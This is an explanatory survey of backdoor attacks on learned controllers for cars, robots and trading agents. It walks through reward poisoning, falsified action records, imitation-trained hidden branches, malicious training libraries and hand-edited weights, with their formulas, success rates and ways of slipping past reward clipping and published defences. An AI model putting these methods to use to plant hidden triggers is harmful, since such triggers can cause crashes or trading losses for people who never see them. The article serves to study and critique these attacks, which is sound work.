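# Hidden triggers in self-driving cars, robots and trading agents: the threat model and the safeguards

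## What is a hidden trigger in a learned controller?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that changes the model's behaviour when a chosen signal appears. The signal is the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is the payload. Security researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers, whose only output is a label. A controller, or "policy" in the technical literature, is a learned function that uses what a system observes to choose its next action, so the payload of a backdoor in a controller is a movement or a trade.

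A driving controller with a hidden trigger can brake correctly in every test its buyer runs, then accelerate when it should brake, and crash, after a car ahead makes a particular sequence of manoeuvres. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, built a case very like this in a traffic simulator. The attacker's car starts 30 to 60 metres ahead in the right-hand lane, changes into the victim's lane while accelerating to 25 metres per second, cruises for one time step, and returns to the right-hand lane at 20 metres per second. Each manoeuvre is normal on a motorway. The trigger is their order and timing, combined with the two cars' relative positions.

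The same simulation shows the parts of a learned controller. At each step the controller receives an observation: in this case the position, speed and heading of its own car and of up to six others nearby. It then picks an action from a list of five (turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up, slow down). In reinforcement learning the controller learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores each step. Yu and Liu's reward penalises collisions, favours speed within the limit, and favours a gap of more than 1.2 seconds to the vehicle in front. What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over a run with later ones discounted:

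$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With Yu and Liu's discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A state's value is the return a controller can expect from that state onwards. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the state of the world from the observation, which is what the sensors deliver and may be wrong or incomplete. An attacker on the road influences the controller through the observation.

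Some controllers learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. A person or an expert program performs the task, and training adjusts the controller until its actions in the recorded situations match the expert's. With either method, an attacker can tamper with the training data (rewards or recorded actions) or the training run itself before deployment.

### The definition and its two measures

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, a paper on defences, give a compact formal definition. Write π(·|x) for the probabilities that a controller assigns to its possible actions on input x, and f_δ(x) for the same input with the trigger δ inserted. The backdoored controller then satisfies

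$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot|x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot|x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot|f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot|f_\delta(x))$$

On ordinary inputs it matches a clean controller, and on triggered inputs it matches a target behaviour that the attacker chose.

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, had earlier defined the requirement in terms of expected returns. In an environment without the trigger, the backdoored controller's return must stay within a small margin of the clean controller's. In an environment with the trigger, the attacker wants it to fall as far below the clean controller's as possible. The clean controller must also do about equally well with and without the trigger. This last condition distinguishes triggers from hazards. If every competent controller crashes when a lorry stops dead in front of it, the stopping lorry is a hazard rather than a trigger.

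Experimenters usually report returns, but a match in returns is weaker than a match in actions, because controllers can earn the same return while driving differently.

Two measures follow from the definition. Attack success rate is how often the controller carries out the payload when the trigger is present. Performance gap is the difference between its performance and a clean controller's when the trigger is absent, which Yu and Liu express as a proportion of the clean return. They report an attack success rate above 98.5% and a performance gap below 3.1%.

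Neither number is easy to compare between studies. Yu and Liu count a success when the car crashes within a set period, whereas Kiourti and colleagues count the frames in which a game-playing agent takes one particular action. An average return can also hide differences in how often controllers fail. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, trained simulated driving controllers to swerve left when two cars passed them at the same moment. With the trigger present, every run failed on all three of their maps. Without it, the backdoored controller on the hardest map earned an average of 268, against 267 for the clean one, but it failed to reach its destination in 33 runs out of 100, while the clean controller failed in 18. On the medium map, the backdoored controller failed 15 times and the clean one 23, so some of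 the difference is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is an input crafted to exploit a pattern that an unaltered, honestly trained network happens to mishandle. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoors in neural networks, describes such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker must use whatever pattern a search turns up, whereas with a backdoor the attacker can choose an inconspicuous trigger first and then train the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were cured, because neural networks are meant to recognise features and treat them specially.

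Poisoning means tampering with training data. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also simply make a model worse. Gu and colleagues discuss earlier work on collaborative training in which an attacker who corrupted 10% of the data made the model get one class of inputs wrong 99% of the time. Anyone who tests the model on held-out data will notice those errors, whereas a backdoor is designed to pass that test.

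Prompt injection targets systems that read text, such as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The attacker puts an instruction where the model will read it, such as on a placard or in a news item, and the unaltered model follows it. A backdoor's trigger can also be a phrase, so the two attacks may look alike from outside. Testing the phrase on a clean copy of the model helps to tell them apart, because an injected instruction is likely to work on the copy too, while a backdoor phrase should have no effect.

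*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between ordinary malware and a backdoored controller with an experiment in simulated two-player games. The researchers first wrote the victim as an explicit program that followed a losing policy if the trigger had appeared and a winning policy otherwise. The program worked, but it was malware in the usual sense, and they rejected it because a user who examined its structure would find the branch. They then trained a single neural network to imitate the program. This produced a backdoored controller, in which the branch is hidden in the network's parameters and reading the code no longer reveals it.

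Accidental defects are harder to distinguish from hidden triggers. Suppose a controller drives well on ordinary inputs but consistently fails on a rare road sign, perhaps because its training data held almost no pictures of that sign. No one intended the fault, yet this behaviour matches the formal definition. The definition also requires that a clean controller ignore the trigger, which rules out some accidental defects. If a second controller trained honestly on the same data also fails on the sign, the fault belongs to the data or the method, and the sign is not a trigger in the sense of Kiourti and colleagues. But training runs differ, so the second controller may handle the sign correctly. The defect then meets every behavioural condition, and the only unmet part of the definition is that an attacker chose the signal.

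So the definition depends partly on intent, which driving tests cannot reveal. An outsider who discovers the weakness and puts the sign up at a junction is exploiting a flaw that nobody planted, much as with an adversarial example. The same failure would count as a backdoor if a data supplier had deliberately caused it by removing pictures of the sign. Only a record of who did what to the data could distinguish the two cases.

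An attacker can choose a trigger that resembles a rare natural input, which makes the difficulty a practical one. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a missing tile in the wall of bricks in the game Breakout, which looks plausible though the game's rules never produce it. They suggest that an unusual arrangement of traffic lights and road markings could be a similar trigger on the road, and they note that a model trained by another organisation may contain defects "whether deliberate or accidental".

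A backdoor can also activate by accident. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a controller meant to react to two cars passing together also reacted to one car passing alone. Runs with such situations, which only resembled the trigger, failed between 78% and 100% of the time. After the experimenters added similar situations with correct driving to the training data, those runs failed at most 13% of the time. A crudely planted backdoor can therefore hurt people the attacker did not target, and ordinary traffic can expose it.

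### From stop signs to moving traffic

Gu and colleagues tested backdoors first on handwritten digits and then on a detector for American traffic signs. Their triggers for the signs were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detectors classified between 90% and 94% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. In a test without a car, the researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on one stop sign near their office and took one photograph, which a backdoored detector classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

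In *BadNets*, the yellow square sticker lowered even the clean detector's average accuracy, from 90% to 82%. Some of the errors a sticker causes therefore have nothing to do with a backdoor, and without a clean model for comparison, an experimenter would attribute all of them to the attack.

The backdoor survived partial retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign detector on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The accuracy of a network derived from a detector without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

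Research on backdoors moved from classifiers' labels to agents' actions in early 2019. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) put a backdoor into an agent that walks through a grid maze with holes in it. The trigger changed which destination the agent headed for. *TrojDRL* appeared a month later, and it is safer to describe it as the first demonstration on Atari games. Kiourti and colleagues call it the first attack of its kind on deep reinforcement learning, but the maze agent came earlier. They used six games, with a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. When the patch was showing, the agents took the attacker's chosen action 99% to 100% of the time. Altering 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to achieve this.

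To trigger the *TrojDRL* backdoor, an attacker has to write pixels into the agent's input, which someone beside a road cannot do. The next studies put the trigger in the agent's environment. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) used traffic conditions on simulated circular tracks as triggers. The backdoored car either drove into the vehicle in front or sped up and slowed down to create a traffic jam. *BACKDOORL* used the opposing player's actions as the trigger. Wang and colleagues note in that paper that an attacker can change what another car's camera sees by driving a car, but cannot make a landmark disappear.

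Chen and colleagues argue that visual triggers are impractical on the road because a printed patch looks different as the distance, angle and light change, so it may fail when the attacker needs it. Driving systems are designed to track the positions of nearby cars in all those conditions. This argument seems right, but their experiments do not test it because the simulator gave the controllers processed features of the surroundings instead of raw camera images or laser scans. It is still unclear whether a real perception system would measure the cars' movements precisely enough to set off the backdoor.

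### What acting over time adds

A controller's actions change what it observes next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture. A car that wrongly accelerates for one step is moving faster and is closer to the vehicle ahead at the next step, possibly in a situation that its training hardly covered, so errors can compound. The car can also recover. If the trigger has gone and there is still room, a controller that returns to normal will brake.

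An attacker who wants a crash has to deal with that second possibility, for example by keeping the trigger in view. Kiourti and colleagues left the patch on the screen in every frame until the agent lost a life. In Breakout, the agent lost a life after 20 to 26 frames on average, compared with 723 for a standard agent shown the same patch. About twenty frames pass between returns of the ball, so the agent typically missed the first ball it had to hit.

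Displaying a trigger for a long time is conspicuous on a road or in a contest. If the controller has memory, meaning it is a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, the payload can continue after the trigger has gone. The current observation may be ordinary by then, so the input x in the formal definition has to stand for the recent history of observations.

This kind of memory fades. Yu and Liu used triggers of at most ten time steps, because a longer pattern would need a more complex network and more training. In the *BACKDOORL* experiments, Wang and colleagues put the limit of their networks' memory at a few hundred steps, so they trained the payload to lose quickly. The resulting agents lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than agents that stood still. Memory may also cause problems for the attacker. Yang and colleagues saw their maze agent start its backdoor behaviour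 without a trigger, and they suspected that the cause was the way the network stores and forgets information.

The results in *BACKDOORL* are also much less clear-cut than those from Atari. The trigger, an opponent standing still for a while, lowered the victim's share of wins by 17 to 37 percentage points across four games. In one of them, a race between two humanoid figures, the victim also lost less often when triggered, in 21% of games instead of 52%, because most of the triggered games ended in a draw.

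A longer trigger made the attack stronger in most of the games. In a race between four-legged figures, the victim won 41% of games after the opponent stood still for five steps, but only 5% after it stood still for a hundred. However, an opponent that stands still for a hundred steps is much easier to notice.

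## How does an attacker who controls training plant a trigger?

An attacker who controls training can change the rewards from which a controller learns, so that the payload earns the highest return whenever the trigger is present. This method, called reward poisoning, works even if the victim's learning algorithm has not been tampered with, because the algorithm learns as usual from the corrupted records. The other main method is imitation, in which the attacker records examples of normal and malicious behaviour, trains a network to copy both, and hands over the finished controller.

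### Why a fixed bonus can fail

The simplest kind of reward poisoning uses fixed rewards. The attacker inserts the trigger into a few observations and, at those steps, replaces the normal reward with +1 if the controller chose the payload action and −1 otherwise. Kiourti and colleagues demonstrated this attack, *TrojDRL*, on Atari games.

But a controller learns to maximise its return, and the next reward is only the first part of that. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the car ahead has just slowed down. Braking leads to a state with a value of 10. Accelerating leads to a crash that ends the run, so the state that follows has a value of 0. With a bonus of 1 for accelerating and a penalty of 1 for braking, the two returns are

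$$\text{accelerate: } 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1, \qquad \text{brake: } -1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$$

The controller still brakes, and the attack has failed.

The attacker could offer more, and in this example any bonus and penalty above 4.5 would make accelerating the better choice. But the amount needed depends on the difference between the two futures, which varies from one situation to the next, and the attacker has to choose a single amount. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that no single amount works for every task. For any bonus the attacker picks, the paper shows how to construct a small task in which the other action keeps the agent alive and earns it the same amount as the bonus at every later step. The paper calculates that the attack then fails at any discount factor above 0.5, and practical systems use higher ones.

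A large bonus can also spoil the controller's normal behaviour, which would give the attack away. Rathbun and colleagues show this with a task that has a fast route and a slow route to the same finish. Each extra step on the slow route is another chance to meet the trigger and collect the bonus, so a controller that has learned the payload may start to dawdle. If the attacker poisons a share β of the steps with a bonus c, and finishing earns F, one extra step pays off when

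$$\beta c > (1-\gamma)F$$

With a poisoning rate of 0.5% and a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus would have to be more than twice the reward for finishing. This problem therefore mainly affects attackers who have raised the bonus to overcome the first problem.

### Cancelling the future

*SleeperNets* adapts the reward to each situation. When the trigger is present, the attacker replaces the reward with

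$$R'(s_\delta, a, s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 if the controller took the payload action a⁺ and 0 if it did not. The second subtracts the discounted value of the state that came next. When the learning algorithm works out the return, it adds that same discounted value back, and the two cancel. In the driving example:

$$\text{accelerate: } (1 - 0) + 0 = 1, \qquad \text{brake: } (0 - 9) + 9 = 0$$

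Accelerating now wins by 1 to 0, and it would win by the same margin if braking led to a state worth a thousand.

The triggered moment is now worth at most 1, while the same moment without the trigger is worth 9 (assuming braking earns no reward of its own). The learner would therefore lower its estimate of whatever action led to the triggered moment, and might learn to avoid that stretch of road. To prevent this, the attacker also changes the reward one step earlier, adding 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 7.2 to make up the difference. The earlier state keeps its old value, so the controller has no reason to drive differently on the way there.

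To do any of this, the attacker needs to know the value of each state. *TrojDRL* intervenes while the agent is acting, so it has to set the reward before the outcome of the run is known. With *SleeperNets*, the attacker waits until the run is over, picks some of its steps at random, estimates the state values from the rewards that followed, and edits the record before the learning algorithm uses it. The trigger therefore never appears while the controller is driving in training. Someone who watched the training runs but not the edited records would see nothing unusual.

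### Two guarantees and what they assume

Rathbun and colleagues prove two results about the altered task. First, a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it takes the payload action there with probability 1. Second, a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. Every policy also has the same value in the ordinary states of both tasks, so the poisoning does not reward the learner for driving differently when the trigger is absent.

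The proofs assume that triggered observations never arise naturally and that each one corresponds to exactly one ordinary observation, so inserting the trigger must not erase a detail that distinguishes two situations. The attacker must also know the value of every state under the controller's current policy, and training must reach an optimal policy. Real training stops before that point, and a real attacker only has estimates of the values, so the theorems describe the result that the attack tends towards.

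The assumption that the trigger never appears in natural observations matters most for cars. It holds for a checkerboard stamped on a camera image, but not for a sequence of lane changes, which ordinary drivers sometimes perform by chance. The learner would then receive normal rewards for some appearances of the sequence and altered rewards for others. Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to work anyway if these chance appearances are rare enough in training, but this is a practical judgement that their theorems do not cover.

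### Results in six simulated tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested *SleeperNets* on two Atari games, a car-racing game, a motorway merge, a robot car that has to reach a goal, and Bitcoin trading on daily prices. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and averaged the results over three training runs with different random seeds. They compared it with *TrojDRL* and with BadRL, an earlier attack that poisons only the states where the payload would do the most damage. The versions they used of both were weaker because *TrojDRL* could not force the agent's actions during training and BadRL used a hand-made trigger.

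The table gives each method's attack success rate. The last column is the *SleeperNets* agents' normal return as a share of a clean agent's return, capped at 100%.

| Task | Payload | *SleeperNets* | *TrojDRL* version | BadRL version | Normal return (*SleeperNets*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Move right | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Q*bert | Move right | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |
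| Car Racing | Turn right | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet everything on a fall | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |

In Highway Merge, the agent should move left to make room for a vehicle joining the road, so merging right can cause a collision. The fixed bonus also hurt performance on Car Racing, where agents poisoned with *TrojDRL* earned only 26.6% of a clean agent's return, and anyone who looked at the scores would have rejected them.

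The results come from only three seeds, and the 96.5% for Safety Car has a standard deviation of 25.4 percentage points, so the attack could reduce normal performance substantially or not at all. The table also shows the best result for each attack among the settings that the researchers tried. Under one of the other settings, *SleeperNets* averaged 66.7% on Bitcoin trading with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which is what two complete successes and one complete failure would produce. An intruder in someone else's training system can't rerun the training to find the best settings, as a researcher can, because the intruder gets only as many attempts as the victim makes.

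The results support the theory unevenly. The Car Racing experiment comes close to a direct test. With the larger of the two bonuses tested, the attack's success rate was about 22% when it did not subtract the future value, 74% when it subtracted half, and 100% when it subtracted all of it. On Highway Merge, however, *SleeperNets* came near 100% without the subtraction, using half the bonus with which *TrojDRL* reached 57%. The advantage there must have come from something else, presumably from editing the record after the run and correcting the earlier reward. In Breakout, every version succeeded.

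The attack needed very little poisoned data. Rathbun and colleagues stopped poisoning whenever the measured success rate was 100%, which cut the poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading, or six steps in a million. To do the same, an attacker would have to keep testing the controller during training as well as edit its data.

The researchers measured success by generating a normal run, adding the trigger to every observation in it, and calculating how likely the agent was to choose the payload action. The 100% figures therefore show that the agent recognises the trigger in many situations, but not that a brief appearance of the trigger would cause a crash or a serious loss. For Bitcoin trading, Rathbun and colleagues suggest in the conference version of *SleeperNets* that the attacks did well because the agent can correct its mistake the next day and risks only one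 day's change in price, which would mean the payload was easy to teach partly because it did little harm.

The triggers were also convenient for the experimenters. The agents that work from images saw a small checkerboard at the top of the picture. Safety Car's distance sensors reported obstacles of one type on all four sides, in a task that contains only one such obstacle. The trading agent received an extra yes-or-no input alongside the market data. Rathbun and colleagues avoided using a false price as the trigger because it might make selling the correct response, and the experiment would then have tested deception instead of a backdoor. That reasoning is sound, but nobody outside the trading system could switch on an input that exists only inside it. The experiments are good evidence about planting a trigger but provide almost no evidence about activating one.

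A test on a physical robot gave much lower numbers. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained navigation controllers in a simulator and ran them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. *SleeperNets* produced the payload in 21.3% of trials with PPO and 11.9% with a related algorithm, and did worse than *TrojDRL* with both. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier attacks to the robot's laser scanner, whose readings change from trial to trial while the patch stays the same. The comparison may be unfair to *SleeperNets*, because they were presenting a rival method and their threat model doesn't let the attacker change the reward function, which *SleeperNets* needs to do. Even so, the 100% seen in simulation may not carry over to a real machine.

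*SleeperNets* requires the attacker to have direct control over the victim's training process, as Rathbun and colleagues state in the conference version. They argue that this is realistic, citing a Verizon report that counted 5,175 server breaches. That count does not show how often intruders reach a training run or edit its rewards unnoticed. The assumption is easier to accept in another case they mention, where a dishonest trainer plants a backdoor in its own agent. Later work, including *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), looks for attacks that need no control over rewards.

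### When the rewards look wrong

In the driving example, *SleeperNets* gives the controller a reward of −9 for braking correctly and adds 7.2 to the reward just before it. If the task's normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, both figures stand out. Rathbun and colleagues say the main limitation of their attack is that these changes can grow without bound, and a victim who scans the rewards for outliers might notice them.

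Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) found in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that *SleeperNets* and *TrojDRL* produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5 in Q*bert, where normal rewards run from 0 to 1. Many training programs routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which could disable these attacks even if nobody suspected one.

The researchers then repeated the experiments with every attack limited to rewards within the task's normal range. On Highway Merge, the success rate of *SleeperNets* fell to 1.5%, even though the attacker could now poison 10% of the steps instead of 0.5%. It fell to 87% on Safety Car and stayed at 100% in Breakout, where a wrong move often carries no penalty. The 100% success rate across all six tasks therefore depended on rewards outside the normal range, which a careful victim would not allow.

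In the driving example, if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can raise the reward for accelerating only to 1 and lower the reward for braking only to 0. Braking is still worth more, at 0 + 9 = 9 compared with 1 for accelerating.

Rathbun and colleagues get around the limit by falsifying the recorded action. Their attack looks for moments when the controller's action turned out well, inserts the trigger, and changes the record to show the payload action instead. In the example, the controller braked and reached the state worth 10. The altered record shows that it saw the trigger, accelerated, and reached the same state. Accelerating now appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, against 9 for braking, and every reward is within the normal range. They call this "inception" because the learner acquires a false memory of what it did.

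With this method, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in five of seven tasks, 93.2% in a simulated network-defence task, and 61.6% on Highway Merge, where results varied widely across the five seeds. Rathbun and colleagues think Highway Merge was harder partly because its rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't punish the correct action, and partly because a crash ends the run immediately. Limits on rewards therefore make some tasks much harder to poison, but they don't stop an attacker who can also rewrite the recorded actions.

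### Copying two policies into one network

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker develops the controller. The user either pays the attacker to train it or downloads it already trained, so the attacker doesn't need to break into any system. The user never sees the training data or the rewards.

The developer first trains two policies. The first learns to win through ordinary training. To train the second, the developer fixes the opponent's policy, reverses the reward so that the agent learns to do badly, and adds a penalty for every step the game continues so that it loses quickly. Wang and colleagues preferred this to designing a losing behaviour by hand for each game. In one of the races, for example, an agent that stands still blocks its opponent's path and forces it to walk around.

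Wang and colleagues next recorded games played by the explicit program, which switches from the winning policy to the losing one when the trigger appears. They had rejected the program itself as too easy to detect. The recordings contain what the program observed and did, but not its internal marker for the trigger. A network that learns to copy them therefore has to work out from the opponent's movements whether the trigger has occurred, and remember the answer afterwards. The researchers used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

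A network that copies a losing policy can carry out a sequence of different actions after a single signal. This gives the attacker more flexibility than *SleeperNets*, whose reward poisoning ties one action to the trigger, so a car made to accelerate would stop accelerating when the trigger disappeared from view.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated contests, with 1,000 games for each measurement. Two were versions of Run to Goal, one with four-legged "ants" and one with humanoids, in which two figures race past each other to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Sumo, each figure tries to make the other fall. The trigger was an opponent standing still, and the table shows how often the victim won.

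| Contest | Clean agent | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger shown | Trigger shown, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

In relative terms, the falls of 17 to 37 percentage points cost the victim between about half and four-fifths of its wins.

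The attack worked least well in Sumo. Even without the trigger, the backdoored agent won seven percentage points less often than a clean one, which a buyer with a clean agent for comparison might notice. When the opponent showed the trigger, the backdoored agent won less often, but most of those wins became draws, and its losses rose only from 29.7% to 34.4%.

The imitation attack also used far more poisoned data than *SleeperNets*, which poisoned at most 0.5% of steps in its main experiments, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and payloads differ. In the ant race, raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 40% reduced the victim's wins under the trigger from 44.2% to 26.0%. A developer who produces all the recordings has little reason to keep the poisoning rate low, because no one else will inspect them.

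Wang and colleagues give self-driving cars and automated trading as reasons for studying the attack, and their conclusion says the threat is present in both, but they tested it in neither. Their experiments used two-player contests in which one player's win is the other's loss. A car on a motorway is surrounded by many other drivers, most of whom have no interest in making it fail. A trading agent usually sees its rivals only through prices and orders, where one attacker's actions mix with everyone else's. The experiments show that a network can learn to treat another agent's behaviour as a trigger, but not whether it could pick out that behaviour in traffic or in a market.

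### Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor

A buyer who suspects a backdoor might try to remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the controller further on normal data. Wang and colleagues tried this with 1,000 normal games for each of four contests. When they showed the trigger again, the victim's winning rate was 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning in three contests and 4.9 points lower in the humanoid race. In all four, it remained below the victim's winning rate without the trigger. The victim recovered a little over half of what it had lost in the ant race and about a fifth in You Shall Not Pass. More than doubling the amount of fine-tuning changed the results by at most about one percentage point.

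Their explanation is that the trigger hardly ever appears in normal games, so fine-tuning strengthens the winning policy without correcting how the network behaves after the trigger. They suspect overfitting caused the drop in the humanoid race.

If that explanation is right, retraining on games that contain the trigger should work better. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) tried a version of this in *PolicyCleanse*, against the same kind of backdoor. They searched for opponent behaviour that made the victim fail, then retrained the victim on a mixture of games with and without that behaviour. They report winning rates at least 3% higher than with fine-tuning on normal games. This fits the explanation, but the method can only correct reactions that the search provokes.

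## How little access is enough to plant one?

An attacker who already controls the training server may not need a backdoor. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to most earlier research. They argue that being able to rewrite the victim's observations and rewards implies "a level of access that would obviate the need to attack".

An attacker who wants to steal the model or hold its owner to ransom can do so immediately from the training server, without a hidden trigger. A trigger is useful to an intruder who wants to control the car later. The intruder may get into the training machines for only one night, while the controller goes on to drive for years in vehicles the intruder cannot reach. A trigger also helps a dishonest developer, the kind of attacker *BACKDOORL* assumes, because a crash that follows a rare signal looks like a fault.

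The objection is stronger when it concerns the effort an attack takes. An intruder who can edit the reward records can probably also replace the finished model file, which takes less time and skill. Elaborate reward poisoning is therefore seldom the easiest option for the people able to carry it out. The attackers below are listed from most to least control over training, though the order is rough because each lacks something different.

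### Code that runs inside the training

Developers usually build training programs partly from downloaded libraries, and a library's supplier can change what the learning algorithm receives without breaking into any system. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* with an attack called TrojanentRL. It replaces the rollout buffer, the part of the program that stores recent observations, actions and rewards until the algorithm learns from them. The malicious buffer contains a small detector for the trigger, white pixels in a corner of the image, and alters the stored experience so that the agent learns to take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears.

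Vyas and colleagues say that this attacker has no training-time access. The attacker doesn't need to break in to the developer's machines, but the malicious code can alter observations, actions and rewards, so the attacker has as much power over training as an intruder would. The attacker still has to know which library the developer will use and what the observations look like.

In tests on six Atari games, the agents shown the trigger took the attacker's action 97% to 100% of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% in Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. *TrojDRL*, which Vyas and colleagues ran for comparison, had almost the same pattern and reached only 27% in Breakout. Rathbun and colleagues had measured 99.8% for their version of *TrojDRL* on that game, so results differ widely between laboratories.

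Vyas and colleagues also claim that the backdoor survives complete retraining, because every controller trained with the malicious buffer will acquire it. They argue for this claim but did not measure it, and it assumes that the developer retrains with the same copy of the library. Switching to a clean copy would presumably produce a clean controller. The malicious code is readable, unlike the hidden branch in *BACKDOORL*, so anyone who compares the buffer's source code with the official version will find it. Vyas and colleagues expect that few people look, because small changes to training code can ruin performance and developers prefer to leave it alone.

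Attackers have already compromised software this way for other purposes. Vyas and colleagues cite two examples. Torchtriton was a malicious package that installers downloaded instead of a real component of the PyTorch machine-learning library, and CVE-2024-3094 was a backdoor that could let an outsider run code on affected machines. These incidents are evidence that attackers could plant a trigger this way, but not that anyone has, because neither involved a learned controller.

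The supplier of a simulator is in a similar position, because the simulator produces every observation and often calculates the reward as well.

### Editing the finished weights

The other attack by Vyas and colleagues, InfrectroRL, begins after training. The attacker takes a finished controller, changes some of its weights (the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron influences the next), and uploads it again, perhaps under a similar name. The attack takes minutes on a graphics processor and requires the model file but no training data.

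The attacker picks one neuron in the first layer and sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside a small trigger area, so that the neuron responds only to that area. For each pixel n inside the area, the attacker chooses the trigger value Δₙ, either black or white, that excites the neuron most. The attacker then adjusts the neuron's constant term so that the complete trigger produces a small positive output λ. For an image with pixel values sₙ, the neuron's output works out as

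$$q(s) = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda - \sum_{n} |w_n (s_n - \Delta_n)|\Big)$$

The neuron multiplies each pixel's difference from the trigger by a large weight wₙ and subtracts the result from λ. If λ is 0.1 and a pixel's weight is 5, the neuron outputs zero when that one pixel is off by 2% of the brightness range. In each later layer, one neuron amplifies the signal and passes it on. The final weights increase the output for the attacker's action and reduce the outputs for the others.

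On ordinary images these neurons output zero, so the network loses only what they contributed to its normal performance. In three of the six Atari games, the edited controllers did as well as the originals. They kept 94% of the original performance in Beam Rider, 87% in Seaquest and 85% in Q*bert, where a buyer who knew the original's published score might notice the drop. When the trigger was visible, they took the attacker's action more than 99% of the time in every game.

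Two published defences, BIRD and SHINE, also failed to remove the backdoor. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SHINE brought an agent poisoned with *TrojDRL* back to 20.9 but left the InfrectroRL agent at −20.4.

However, the precision that stops ordinary images from setting off the backdoor also makes the trigger hard to present through a camera. An experimenter can set the pixels of an Atari screen exactly, but a camera will rarely reproduce the values of a printed patch to within 2%. An attacker on a road would therefore need a neuron that responds to a wider range of values, and would have to accept more accidental activations.

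Robots usually need continuous commands, such as a force for each joint, rather than a choice from a short list. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) edited finished controllers for simulated robots that take continuous commands. The controllers were Decision Transformers and two related types of model, which learn from recordings to predict the next action from the recent history and the return the user requests. Reward poisoning has little effect on these models because they copy recorded actions. When Dai and colleagues varied the reward attached to the payload action, the attack's success rate hardly changed.

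*TrojanTO* needs the model file and a set of recorded runs equal to 0.3% of the trajectories. The attacker keeps the longer runs, which are more likely to show good performance, and adds the trigger, a change to three of the robot's state readings, to a single step in each batch of training examples. The attacker then alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model's weights until the trigger reliably produces the action the attacker chose.

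Across six tasks and three types of model, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on average, and the controllers kept 91% of their normal return. Success rates ranged from 100% in a running task to 30% for one model in a maze. They also depended on the payload. In a preliminary test on a walking robot, Dai and colleagues could teach commands at the extremes of the range almost every time, but a command in the middle worked only 11% of the time. The extreme commands, which use full force, are also the ones most likely to do damage.

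This trigger tolerates more error than the InfrectroRL formula implies. When Dai and colleagues randomly scaled each trigger value by up to 10%, success fell from 98% to 78% for the walking robot and by no more than 2.5 percentage points for two others.

### A base model that others fine-tune

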